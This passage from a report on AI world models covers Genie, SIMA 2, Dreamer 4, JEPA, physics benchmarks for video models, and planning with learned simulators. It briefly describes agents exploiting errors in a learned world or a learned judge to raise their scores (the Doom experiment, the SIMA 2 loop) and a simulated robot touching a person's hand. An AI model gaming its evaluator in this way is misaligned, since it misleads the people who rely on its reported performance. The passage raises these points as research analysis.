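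Users can also type changes while they explore, such as rain or a new character, which Google DeepMind calls "promptable world events". An agent can take only a narrow range of actions itself. It can move around, but it can't directly perform many of the events that text can trigger. An agent that can walk through a kitchen but not pick up a cup won't learn much about cups there. According to the announcement, Genie 3 also has trouble with several independent agents in one scene, doesn't reproduce real places accurately, often garbles written text, and supports only minutes of interaction rather than hours.

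### Project Genie and Genie 4

On 29 January 2026, nine days after the Davos panel, Google opened Genie 3 to the public through Project Genie, a web app for subscribers to its most expensive AI plan in the United States. Users describe a world and a character, preview the scene as a still image, and then explore it. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026), in *Project Genie*, warned that the worlds don't always follow real physics and that characters can be slow to respond. The app limited each session to 60 seconds and left out promptable events.

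Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 in late October 2026. It generates sound, including speech, along with the picture, and the company claims better physics and more natural human movement. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as with Genie 3. Google DeepMind had claimed a "few minutes" for Genie 3 in 2025, but the comparison is with the limit of its public version, as the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 explains in *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page claims only "around a minute" of continuous interaction and lists drifting details and disappearing objects among the remaining problems, especially in long sessions. So the advertised session length didn't grow between August 2025 and the end of 2026, although quality and control improved.

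Genie 4 also shares its work with a language model, a change that matters more for Hassabis's argument. It builds on Gemini Omni, one of Google's multimodal models, and works alongside another, Gemini 3.8 Flash. When a prompt describes a complicated event, Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks it into steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user intervenes. 虎嗅网 reports that the researchers call this combination of a language model and a diffusion model a "hybrid world model", and gives the example of a stove that catches fire. Smoke should follow, then the sprinklers should come on, and the people in the room should react. A network that only predicts the next frame can lose track of such a sequence. In Genie 4, some of the knowledge of cause and effect comes from Gemini, and the frame generator turns it into images.

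A small group of testers had access to Genie 4 first. gen-ai.news' *Genie 4 is now available* (2026) gives 18 November as the date of the rollout to subscribers. Developers can now use the model through Google's API.

### Waymo's simulated roads

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, announced a driving simulator based on Genie 3, called the Waymo World Model, on 6 February, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). Developers of driving simulators usually train them only on footage from their own cars, which includes little or no footage of rare sights such as tornadoes and elephants. Waymo (2026) started from Genie 3, which had already learned from a huge and varied collection of videos, and trained it further on driving. The new model generates camera images and lidar data, the distance measurements that the car makes with laser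 pulses.

Engineers can control the simulation by specifying how the car drives, by arranging the road, signals and other traffic, or by describing the weather and time of day in words. For example, they can take a real drive and simulate what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding. Other simulators reconstruct a recorded street in 3D, but the image breaks down when the car leaves the recorded route, because no camera captured what is there. The Waymo World Model generates plausible imagery for the missing parts. Engineers can also use it to convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's own sensors would have recorded.

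This also makes the answers hard to check. Whether the car could have gone ahead safely depends on how the other driver would have reacted, which no recording shows. The model's answer is a guess based on how drivers in its training data behaved. Waymo's announcement includes many demonstrations but no error rates for such predictions. A simulated elephant can still help test whether the car's software does something absurd, but using the model to show that a maneuver is safe would require evidence that simulated drivers brake and swerve as often as real ones do.

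### SIMA 2: an agent inside a generated world

An agent can use a world model externally, as a place to practice, or internally, to look ahead. Google DeepMind has so far mostly used Genie for practice. Genie receives the agent's key presses, but no information about the agent's goal, and returns the next frame, as a video game would.

The agent is usually a version of SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), which follows instructions in 3D games. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes the latest version, built from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast Gemini model. The agent receives the instruction and recent screen images, but none of the game's internal data. It outputs text that other software converts into key presses and mouse movements, and it can also reason in words or talk to the user. If someone tells it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it works out that this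 means the red one.

Most of SIMA 2's training data came from recordings of people playing games. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards, while others followed live instructions from a second person. Gemini Pro, a larger model, added written reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good examples, so that SIMA 2 would learn to connect words with movements. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check for success.

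In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players. But those players had the same time limits as the agents, in some cases only three seconds, and did better without them. In two games it had never encountered, Minecraft and the Viking village-building game ASKA, SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. People playing for the first time succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks, which shows how hard the tests were. The SIMA Team warns against comparing these figures directly with the agent's, because people failed mostly by running out of time, while the agent failed mostly by exploring poorly.

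In the same paper, the team tested Gemini without the extra training. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the tasks in the training games and Pro on 7.0%, even after a lot of work on the prompts. The team concludes that models don't learn to act skillfully in a 3D world from text and images, and that developers have to train this skill separately. This supports Hassabis's view that something was missing from the multimodal models of 2025. But the test can't distinguish a failure of understanding from a failure of control. A model could correctly predict what happens when a character jumps and still fail because it presses the key half a second late.

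The extra training also made the model worse at some other tasks. The final agent scored 8% lower than the original Flash-Lite on a coding benchmark, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on graduate-level science questions. The team describes these losses as modest, but the drop in science is substantial if the goal is one system that does everything.

The team then placed SIMA 2 in photorealistic towns and landscapes generated by Genie 3. Although the agent had trained only in games and research environments, it could find its way to places the researchers named. They report no success rates for these tests, so it is unclear how reliably the agent can do this.

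### Learning without human examples

Scenes that Genie can generate without limit would be of little use for training if people still had to write every task and grade every attempt. SIMA 2's self-improvement loop gives both jobs to Gemini:

1. One Gemini model looks at the current scene and proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the recording and gives it a score from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of recordings.
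4. The researchers train SIMA 2 on the scored attempts, and the loop starts again.

To isolate the effect of practice, the researchers first ran the loop in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. Scores rose each round until they passed 50 across the whole set, and on some tasks they exceeded those of human recordings. The team also ran the loop in scenes from Genie 3, so learned models supplied the world as well as the tasks and the grades.

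This is close to the self-improvement that Hassabis discussed on the panel, extended to a field where no program can check the answer. It also has the problem seen in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment, where the controller learned to exploit errors in its dream. An agent that trains against a learned judge in a learned world can improve its score by exploiting the mistakes of either. In ASKA the game is real, so only the judge can be wrong. In a Genie scene, an agent could learn from a faulty simulation that doors open when it walks into them, and the judge could still score this as a success.

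SIMA 2 chooses its next key presses directly from recent images and its written reasoning. For longer tasks, the team had Gemini Pro give it instructions at intervals and keep a written summary of what had happened so far. Working together, the two models built a campfire from a diagram. The system plans in words at the higher level and in key presses at the lower level, but no part of it generates future video frames to simulate a plan's outcome.

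Speed is one obstacle to doing that with Genie. Suppose a robot had to compare 20 possible movements, each lasting five seconds. Genie 3 generates video in real time, so simulating them one after another would take 100 seconds. Simulating them in parallel would still take five seconds and require 20 times the hardware. Given these limits, it makes sense that Hassabis wants world models efficient enough for practical planning.

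### Dreamer 4: practice inside the model

Google DeepMind's Dreamer agents train inside a world model's predictions, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom player did. Their best-known test is finding diamonds in Minecraft. Each game has a new, randomly generated world, and the player has to gather materials and craft better and better tools to get a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get one.

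An earlier version of Dreamer learned to collect diamonds by playing. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes it as the first agent to do so from scratch, without human examples. Every agent the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. When they blocked different training signals in turn, they found that Dreamer relied mostly on learning to predict its environment and less on task rewards.

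A robot can't practice for 100 million steps in a real kitchen without damaging things, so Dreamer 4 was trained to play Minecraft without any practice in the game itself. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it is the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recorded play. Its world model has 2 billion parameters. A tokenizer with 400 million compresses each frame into 256 tokens, and a dynamics model with 1.6 billion predicts how the tokens will change. The world model can process 192 frames at once, which is just under ten seconds of play at Minecraft's 20 updates per second.

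An agent can learn from recorded play by copying the keys a person pressed at each screen, which researchers call behavioral cloning. The weakness of this method, as of training on shortest routes in the Manhattan taxi experiment, is that the data contains few examples of recovering from a mistake. Inside a world model, the agent can make a mistake that nobody recorded, see the predicted result, and learn to recover.

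In the paper's comparisons, Dreamer 4 did much better than the offline version of VPT, an OpenAI agent, while using 100 times less data. It also reached each stage more reliably and quickly than agents that used behavioral cloning. A third comparison is more relevant to LLMs. The researchers trained several cloning agents on top of different networks, and the one built on Dreamer 4's world model did better than those built on Gemma 3, Google's open language model, or trained from scratch. Learning to predict video evidently produced a better basis for acting in Minecraft than learning mainly to predict text. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the world model had already learned from Minecraft video while Gemma 3 is a general-purpose model.

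Obtaining diamonds for the first time is also different from obtaining them reliably, and Minecraft is a game with fixed rules and a great deal of recorded play. Still, Dreamer 4 comes closer than Genie to what Hassabis described to Kantrowitz. The agent simulates many trajectories and learns from them which actions are best. It does most of this during training, so it can act quickly without running new simulations.

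### Predicting pixels or abstract features

Genie and Dreamer 4 both compress video before they predict it, but their tokenizers have to keep enough information to rebuild the picture. Yann LeCun has long argued that this is a mistake. The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed, drops the requirement. The difference lies in the error that each kind of training reduces. A model that predicts pictures compares

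predicted next frame with actual next frame

while a joint-embedding model compares

P(E(current frame), action) with E(next frame)

where E is an encoder that turns a frame into a list of numbers, called features, and P is the predictor. Training adjusts both, so the encoder can learn to leave out whatever the predictor can't predict.

A 720p video frame contains about 2.8 million color values, or 66 million per second at 24 frames per second. If the video shows a robot pushing a cup across a table while leaves move outside the window, most of those values describe the leaves, the grain of the wood and the camera noise. A video model uses much of its capacity to make these details look right. A joint-embedding model can ignore them and represent mainly the cup, the hand and the edge of the table. It also needs less computation to make predictions, because it doesn't generate images.

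Systems like Genie largely avoid the blurring that critics of pixel prediction also used to object to. If a leaf is equally likely to blow left or right, a network that minimizes its average error will predict a blur in between. A diffusion model instead generates one of the possible outcomes sharply, though it still has to generate the movement of every leaf.

The leading example of the other method is V-JEPA 2, from Meta, where LeCun then worked. According to the survey *World Models*, the developers hid parts of more than a million hours of internet video, and the network learned to predict the features of the hidden parts. It then correctly identified the action in 77.3% of clips of people handling objects. In kitchen videos, its top five guesses about what the person would do next included the right answer about 40% of the time.

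None of that video included actions in the form a planner needs. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) added them in a second stage of training, with only 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The resulting model predicts how the features will change after a given movement. The robot receives an image of the goal, and the system searches for movements that are predicted to bring the features closest to those of that image. The robot could pick up and move objects in places where it had never trained, without a reward or any examples of the task. For longer jobs, people had to supply a series of intermediate goals. Hassabis complains that physical data are scarce, so it is encouraging that the model used only one hour of robot data for about every 16,000 hours of ordinary video.

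A model that predicts features can collapse, where E gives the same list of numbers for every frame. P can then predict the list perfectly and the error falls to zero, but the model has learned nothing. Pixel prediction rules this out because the target is the actual next frame, which the model can't change. Joint-embedding models need extra measures to prevent collapse, such as computing the target with a separate, slowly changing copy of the encoder.

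The encoder may also discard information that later turns out to matter. V-JEPA 2's developers acknowledge that its planning can only be as good as the information in its features. Even the first Genie, whose tokenizer had to preserve the picture, showed a small version of this problem. When Bruce and colleagues had its latent action model read compressed tokens instead of raw pixels, users' actions had less effect on the video, probably because compression had removed some information about movement.

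Generating pixels also has practical advantages. A person can see a cup pass through a table in a generated scene, but can't spot that error in a list of features. SIMA 2 takes in ordinary images, so it can enter any Genie scene without being modified, and a Gemini model can grade the resulting video. Waymo needs complete camera and lidar data because its driving software uses both as input.

Generating images seems worth the computation for training and testing agents that work from camera images. Predicting features seems better for a robot that has to compare many possible movements before choosing one, since it doesn't need a picture of each future. Dreamer 4 falls between these approaches, because researchers can turn its tokens back into images to inspect them, but its policy can learn directly from the compressed predictions.

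## How well do video and world models capture physics and cause and effect?

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that "one way to exhibit understanding is to be able to generate it", and gave Veo's videos of liquids and moving objects as his example. According to The Decoder, he had earlier written that such models capture "some of the real structure of the physical world". He concedes that Veo's physics is not fully accurate, so the question is whether a model that can generate a realistic scene understands the scene's physics to some degree.

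The idea resembles the physicist Richard Feynman's saying that he did not understand what he could not create, but Hassabis needs the converse, that a system understands what it can create. A video generator might produce a convincing splash by imitating the many splashes in its training data. Imitation and understanding give the same result on familiar scenes, so to tell them apart, researchers have to use scenes unlike the training data, or change something in a scene and check that the right things change with it.

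### Simulated collisions

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, made all their training videos, so they knew exactly what the training data covered. The videos show simple two-dimensional scenes in which a ball moves at constant speed, two balls collide without losing energy, or a ball falls in an arc. They trained video diffusion models from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million clips. Each model received the first three frames of a clip, enough to work out the balls' speeds, and generated the rest. A program then measured the balls' speeds in the generated video.

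The models were tested on one of the simplest laws in mechanics, that a ball keeps its speed when no force acts on it. When a single ball's speed and size were within the range of the training data, the best model's average error was 0.012. That is close to perfect, since the measuring program itself had an error of 0.010 on real simulator footage. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, in experiments where speeds mostly ran from 1 to 4. More data did not reliably help. As the training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million clips, a medium-sized model's error outside the range went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358.

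Further experiments suggest why. Kang and colleagues trained a model only on slow balls (1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0), then tested it on balls of medium speed. The balls in its videos tended to speed up or slow down until they resembled the training data. Another model, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. A third, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a blue square, and such changes occurred in all 1,400 tests of this kind. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models copy the most similar training case instead of applying a rule. The models matched cases by color first, then by size, speed and finally shape.

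The models did much better at combining familiar parts. In a more complicated simulation, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. After the largest model trained on six combinations, people judged 67% of its videos of new combinations physically implausible. After it trained on 60, they judged only 10% implausible. The figure was 24% for a smaller model trained on the same 60, so model size mattered too. In the collision experiments, errors also stayed small for new pairs of speeds if the training data surrounded them on all sides.

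Veo was trained on far more varied video than Kang and colleagues' models, and most everyday scenes probably resemble combinations of things in its training data. It could therefore get most of them right without having learned any general law, much as the transformer in the orbit experiment made near-perfect predictions without learning Newton's law. Kang and colleagues' largest model had only 456 million parameters and wasn't trained on real footage, so Veo may not make the same mistakes. Intuitive physics doesn't require knowing laws, since most people can catch a ball without them, but people with an everyday grasp of physics don't expect a slow ball to turn around by itself.

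### Filmed experiments

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested commercial and research models on real events. They filmed 66 experiments with solids, fluids, light, heat and magnets, recording each one twice from three angles. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that clip, usually with a description of the scene, and has to generate the next five seconds. In one experiment, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes, so the dominoes beyond it should stay standing.

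The benchmark, Physics-IQ, compares where things move, when they move and how much, and also how far the pixels differ. For the "where" measure, a program marks every pixel in which something moved at any time, and calculates

overlap = pixels that move in both videos / pixels that move in either

If the real dominoes move across 1,000 pixels and the generated ones across 1,500, with 800 in common, the overlap is 800/1,700, or 47%. Even two takes of the same real experiment overlap by only 68% on average, because dominoes never fall exactly the same way. Motamed and colleagues therefore scaled the final score so that a second real take gets 100.

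In a January 2025 physics test of eight video systems, Google's VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora lowest, at 10.0. The researchers also measured realism by having Gemini 1.5 Pro pick the generated video from pairs of real and generated ones. It was right 86.9% of the time for one version of Google's Lumiere but only 55.6% for Sora, barely better than guessing, so the most realistic system had the worst physics score. In a video from another system, Runway Gen 3, each frame looks fine by itself, but when someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water, a candle appears from nowhere and catches fire.

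Motamed and colleagues describe physical understanding as "unrelated to visual realism", which is a stronger claim than their data support. They found no significant correlation between the two, but they tested only eight systems, and with so few a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be significant. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera shots when told not to, which isn't a mistake about physics. The result does show that realistic video can still be physically impossible, which is a problem for Hassabis's standard of video that is "satisfying to the human eye".

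### Newer scores

Those scores are now out of date. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and tested six newer models. Of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained irrelevant movement that the program had counted as part of the experiment. They corrected both problems, rewrote the prompts to suit each model, and gave every video equal weight.

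| Model | Overall score | Where things move | Where and when they move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 | 52.7 | 21.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 | 47.1 | 26.9 |
| Wan 2.2 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 20.5 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 29.1 | 40.4 | 22.0 |
| Sora 2 (April 2026) | 26.5 | 37.3 | 27.0 |
| P-Video | 25.3 | 38.6 | 16.4 |

All six are much better at showing where movement happens than when it happens. These scores can't be compared directly with those of 2025 because the scoring formula has changed. With the original formula and prompts, the best score for a model that starts from a single image rose from 22.8 in January 2025 to 42.8 in October 2025. The later score was from a single run of Sora 2. Among the models that Rädsch and colleagues ran four times, Wan 2.2 had the best average, 35.4.

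Sora 2's results are a reason not to treat any of these scores as a measure of physics alone. With the new formula and the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in October, soon after its release, but averaged only 15.7 in April 2026. The rewritten prompts, which asked for a still camera, raised the April score to 26.5, largely because the camera moved less, so part of the score measures how well the model follows instructions. The benchmark also penalizes a video that shows a physically possible outcome other than the one filmed. *PVBench* (2026) instead measures the generated objects themselves on 46 dimensions, including whether their motion obeys conservation laws.

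### Veo as a problem solver and a robot simulator

Two other Google DeepMind papers tested Veo, which neither Physics-IQ study included, and their results were more favorable to Hassabis. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 a starting image and an instruction for each of dozens of tasks it had not been trained to do, and generated 18,384 videos. In some, objects burned, floated or were slowed by air resistance as real objects would be.

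The evidence on physics consists of examples, which the researchers judged themselves from 12 videos per task. They counted even one success as a sign that Veo has an ability, and reserved the word "reliably" for success rates near 100%. The tests with proper statistics covered other skills, such as moving a dot through a maze. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5×5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released about half a year earlier. Veo 3 could reach 78% with an average success rate as low as one in seven per attempt, so a planner that can't recognize which attempt succeeded would gain much less.

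A language model also rewrites the prompt before it reaches Veo, and Wiedemer and colleagues think that language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles in their tests. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the image, so generating video seems to help with those. Two of the researchers, Priyank Jaini and Robert Geirhos, also led the work on Physics-IQ. The two papers are compatible, since a model can sometimes get something right without being accurate enough to rely on.

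The other paper, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), checks Veo's predictions against real outcomes. The team fine-tuned Veo 2 on recordings of robots so that it predicts what a robot's four cameras will record, given their current images and a series of planned arm positions. The team can then run a robot's policy inside the model. The policy chooses a movement, Veo generates the result, and the policy responds to it. After eight seconds, a person judges whether the simulated robot has done its task. The team compared these results with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, using eight versions of the policy and five tasks.

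Veo ranked the policies accurately. The team then tested the best policy after adding a colored cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. Veo correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance least and the unfamiliar objects most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though it was calculated from only a few conditions.

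Predicted success rates can correlate highly with the real ones and still be wrong. If a simulator predicts rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, and the real ones are 50%, 60% and 70%, the correlation is 1. Veo's predictions were also too low. Such errors matter little for choosing the better of two policies, but a great deal for deciding whether a robot is safe enough to work near people.

The simulator also exposed dangerous behavior. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it did so without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The team reproduced both mistakes with real robots and props. *WorldGym* reports a similarly high correlation between success rates in another video world model and real success rates, with a vision-language model as the judge.

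This is the best evidence for Hassabis's inference. The team had to add recorded robot actions, but it credits Veo's original training on general video for the ability to simulate new objects and backgrounds. That training was therefore useful for predicting real events. The simulator still had trouble with contact between the gripper and small objects, and an extra object sometimes appeared from nowhere. Consistent simulations of a minute or more remained a goal.

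### Predicting what a change would do

Even a perfect forecast of what usually happens next can be useless for choosing an action. Suppose a company has recordings of 1,000 drives past a row of parked cars. In 100 of them, a child runs out. The driver sees the child in time to react, but the camera's view of the child is blocked.

| | Driver brakes hard | Driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Child runs out | 90 drives, 9 collisions | 10 drives, 8 collisions |
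| Road is clear | 10 drives, no collisions | 890 drives, no collisions |

In these recordings, a collision follows 9 of the 100 cases of hard braking (9%) and 8 of the 900 other drives (0.9%). Drivers brake when there is danger, so a video model that learns this pattern will correctly predict more collisions after braking. A planner that relied on the model would rate braking as ten times as dangerous as driving on.

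To choose an action, the planner needs to know what would happen if the car braked, or kept going, in all 1,000 drives:

- P(collision | set to brake) = 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0% = 1%
- P(collision | set to keep going) = 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 0% = 8%

Braking actually reduces the risk from 8% to 1%. The two kinds of prediction would agree if the video showed the child, because the model could then compare drives with the same danger. They would also agree if the car had braked at random, as in an experiment. Internet video doesn't guarantee either condition. Motamed and colleagues mention the argument that children learn cause and effect by playing with toys, whereas a video model can only observe. The survey *World Models* leaves open whether observation is enough.

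Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether video models capture cause and effect in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*. They built 50 simulated chain reactions with about 19 objects each, then reran the simulations after removing, moving or resizing one object, or changing its mass. A good model should change whatever depends on that object and leave everything else the same. Nine openly available video models did both badly in 225 pairs of scenes. The best scores for preserving motion that should have stayed the same were about 0.25 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sometimes a model generated almost the same video before and after a change that should have altered the outcome.

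The models also did poorly on the unaltered scenes. Their average overlap with the true motion was 0.194 when only location counted and 0.043 when both location and timing counted. Stretching or compressing the generated videos to fit the true timing raised the second figure only to 0.063.

The experiment also addresses whether a model makes an apple fall because of the scene's physics or because the prompt mentions it, a doubt raised in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026). When the prompt described only the starting scene, the models averaged 0.193 on questions about which events occurred and how they were connected. When the prompt described the whole chain of events, they averaged 0.325, but their score for where and when things moved rose only to 0.067. Some of the understanding that a generated video appears to show may therefore come from the person who wrote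 the prompt.

Nobody could predict a long chain of collisions exactly from one image, and unlike Physics-IQ, the benchmark doesn't adjust its scores for that. But 84% of the failures in a sample of 90 videos began with a simpler problem, when the scene became inconsistent or an expected event never happened. The result covers open models in October 2026. It doesn't show how Google's best models would do, because the nine models tested did not include Veo or Genie.

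Models that a user can steer need tests of their own. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) criticizes earlier physics tests for being designed mostly for passive viewing, and tests physics while a user moves through the scene with the keyboard. *WMEval* (2026) carries out the same actions in a world model and in the game engine Unity, then checks the world model's result against Unity's record of the true state. It found that current models have considerable room for improvement on qualities that ordinary measures of visual similarity miss. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that scores for different models are hard to compare because the models offer different controls.

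### How accurate the predictions need to be

Planning doesn't require perfect physics. In the example of the robot and the ceramic cup, sliding the cup carried a 20% risk of breaking it, and lifting it was the better choice. With the same points, lifting stays better as long as the model estimates that risk at more than about 6%, so an estimate of 10%, half the actual risk, would still lead to the right decision.

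More generally, if the model's estimate of every plan's value is within ε of the true value, the plan it rates highest can be at most 2ε worse than the best plan. In the worst case, the model overrates the chosen plan by ε and underrates the best one by ε.

However, the margin has to hold for every plan the planner considers, not just on average. If a planner searches through 1,000 bad plans and the model wrongly rates 1% of them as excellent, ten bad plans will look excellent. A more thorough search finds more of these mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom player had the same problem when it learned to exploit errors in its world model's simulation of the game.

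Long plans demand much more accuracy at each step. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the plan, a 90% chance of predicting the whole sequence correctly requires the following:

| Steps | Length at 24 frames per second | Accuracy needed per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 seconds | 98.95% |
| 100 | 4 seconds | 99.89% |
| 1,000 | 42 seconds | 99.99% |

In practice many errors are small, and what matters is whether they grow. Suppose each step adds an error of ε to an object's predicted position and multiplies the existing error by L. After n steps, the total is

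ε × (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

or simply nε if L is 1. With an error of 0.1 mm per step, the total after 100 steps is 1 mm if L is 0.9, 1 cm if L is 1, and 26 cm if L is 1.05. A ball that settles at the bottom of a bowl is like the first case, because its starting position hardly affects where it ends up. A chain of collisions is like the last, since each impact magnifies small differences in angle. The same model could therefore be good enough for putting fruit in a bowl and useless for billiards.

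A robot that replans every half second needs accurate predictions for only the next few seconds, so Veo's eight-second clips may be long enough for simple handling tasks. But replanning doesn't help after an irreversible mistake, such as breaking a cup.

Frame-by-frame prediction is hopeless for Hassabis's other example, the four-year degree, which would take about 3 billion frames at 24 frames per second.

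## How would a world model and a language model be combined?

A language model can outline a four-year degree in a few sentences because it can skip everything that happens between exams. A video model can predict a robot's next few seconds in detail, but not much further ahead. Hassabis wants a system that plans at both scales, so combining the two is an obvious thing to try. But he has described the combination in several ways, which would lead to quite different systems.

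At Davos, Kantrowitz asked Hassabis whether a model with a lot of hard-coded parts could ever count as AGI. Hassabis said it depends on what "a lot" means, and that he is very interested in hybrid systems, which others call neuro-symbolic because they join neural networks to explicit symbols and rules. His examples were AlphaFold, the Go program AlphaGo, and AlphaEvolve, which joins an LLM to an evolutionary method. In the same interview, he described a plan to merge Google's models into one, which sounds like the opposite of a hybrid.

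His remarks and Google's products point to three designs:

- A neural network proposes moves, and a search algorithm tests them.
- A language model calls on a separate model, which either simulates an action or carries it out.
- One network handles language, video and action together.

### Neural networks with search

In Go, a position often has about 200 legal moves, so looking just four moves ahead means more than a billion sequences. AlphaGo, which DeepMind introduced in 2016, used two neural networks to narrow this down. A policy network, trained on the games of strong human players, gave each legal move a probability P. A value network estimated the chance of winning from a position. AlphaGo combined them with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations. One round works like this:

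1. The program starts at the current position and follows the tree downwards, always taking the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average result of earlier rounds that went through the move, and U is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had little attention.
2. On reaching a position that isn't in the tree yet, the program adds it, and the policy network rates the moves available there.
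3. The value network estimates the chance of winning from the new position. AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a fast, rough game played to the end.
4. The program updates Q for every move on the path.

The bonus is

U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where N is the number of visits to this move, the total covers all moves from the same position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried move A eight times, with an average result of 0.50, and move B once, with a result of 0.48. The policy network gave A a probability of 60% and B 30%. A's bonus is 0.6 × 3 / 9 = 0.20 and B's is 0.3 × 3 / 2 = 0.45, so B has the higher total, 0.93 against 0.70, and gets the next round. If that round produces an estimate of only 0.20, B's average drops to 0.34 and its total to 0.66. A now leads with 0.71, and the search returns to it.

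After many thousands of rounds of search, AlphaGo played the move it had explored most. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. It could look ahead because its programmers had written the rules of Go into the software. Those rules were a perfect world model, but nobody can write out rules like that for what happens in a kitchen.

MuZero, which followed in 2019, learned its own model. One network turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers. A second uses those numbers and a candidate action to predict the numbers for the next situation and any reward. A third rates the available moves and estimates the value of the situation, as AlphaGo's two networks did. The search works much as before, except that the second network replaces the rules of the game whenever the program moves down the tree.

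MuZero's training only requires the numbers to lead to good predictions of rewards, values and moves a few steps ahead, not to reproduce the board. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although the only information it was given about the rules was which moves were legal in the actual position. It also set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari games.

This is very close to what Hassabis described to Kantrowitz, a system that imagines many trajectories and chooses between them. But MuZero's model holds only what helps predict the score of one game. The robot in the cup example could switch from a ceramic cup to a plastic one without relearning any physics, because its predictions were separate from its goals. MuZero learns the two together, so its model may lack what a new goal requires.

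AlphaEvolve, from 2025, searches through computer programs instead of moves, and an LLM makes the proposals:

1. Software picks a high-scoring program from a database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt.
2. Gemini proposes changes to the code.
3. An evaluator runs the new program and gives it a score.
4. The best programs go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

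AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. AlphaEvolve has no world model and doesn't need one, because its evaluator actually runs each program. A robot that tested its ideas by physically trying them would break many objects.

A world model could replace the evaluator wherever real tests are slow or dangerous. The LLM would propose plans, the world model would predict the result of each, and a scoring program would rank those results. This is probably the simplest way to add a world model to an LLM, but it would have the same problem as the Doom player, which exploited its model's errors.

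### Gemini Robotics: a planner and a controller

Google DeepMind's robots already divide the work between a language model and a second model, but the second model controls the robot rather than simulating the world. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the current version, which dates from 30 July. The language model, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), talks to people, monitors the room and plans the steps. The other main part, an action model, turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands.

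According to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. It accepts text, images, video and sound, but its only output is text. As Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain, developers register the action model as a tool, and the planner calls it much as a chatbot calls a search engine. The loop has four steps:

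1. ER 2 receives the user's request and live video.
2. It writes the next instruction and sends it to the action model.
3. The action model moves the robot.
4. ER 2 watches the video to judge whether the step has worked, then sends the next instruction or tries again.

An example in the Gemini Robotics Team's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the report on an earlier version, shows how little information passes between the two models. A user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London. The planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then sends the action model the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model breaks this into steps that take a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe, and sometimes into single motions, such as moving the gripper to the left. The planner supplies no angles or forces, so the action model has to work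 these out from its own camera images.

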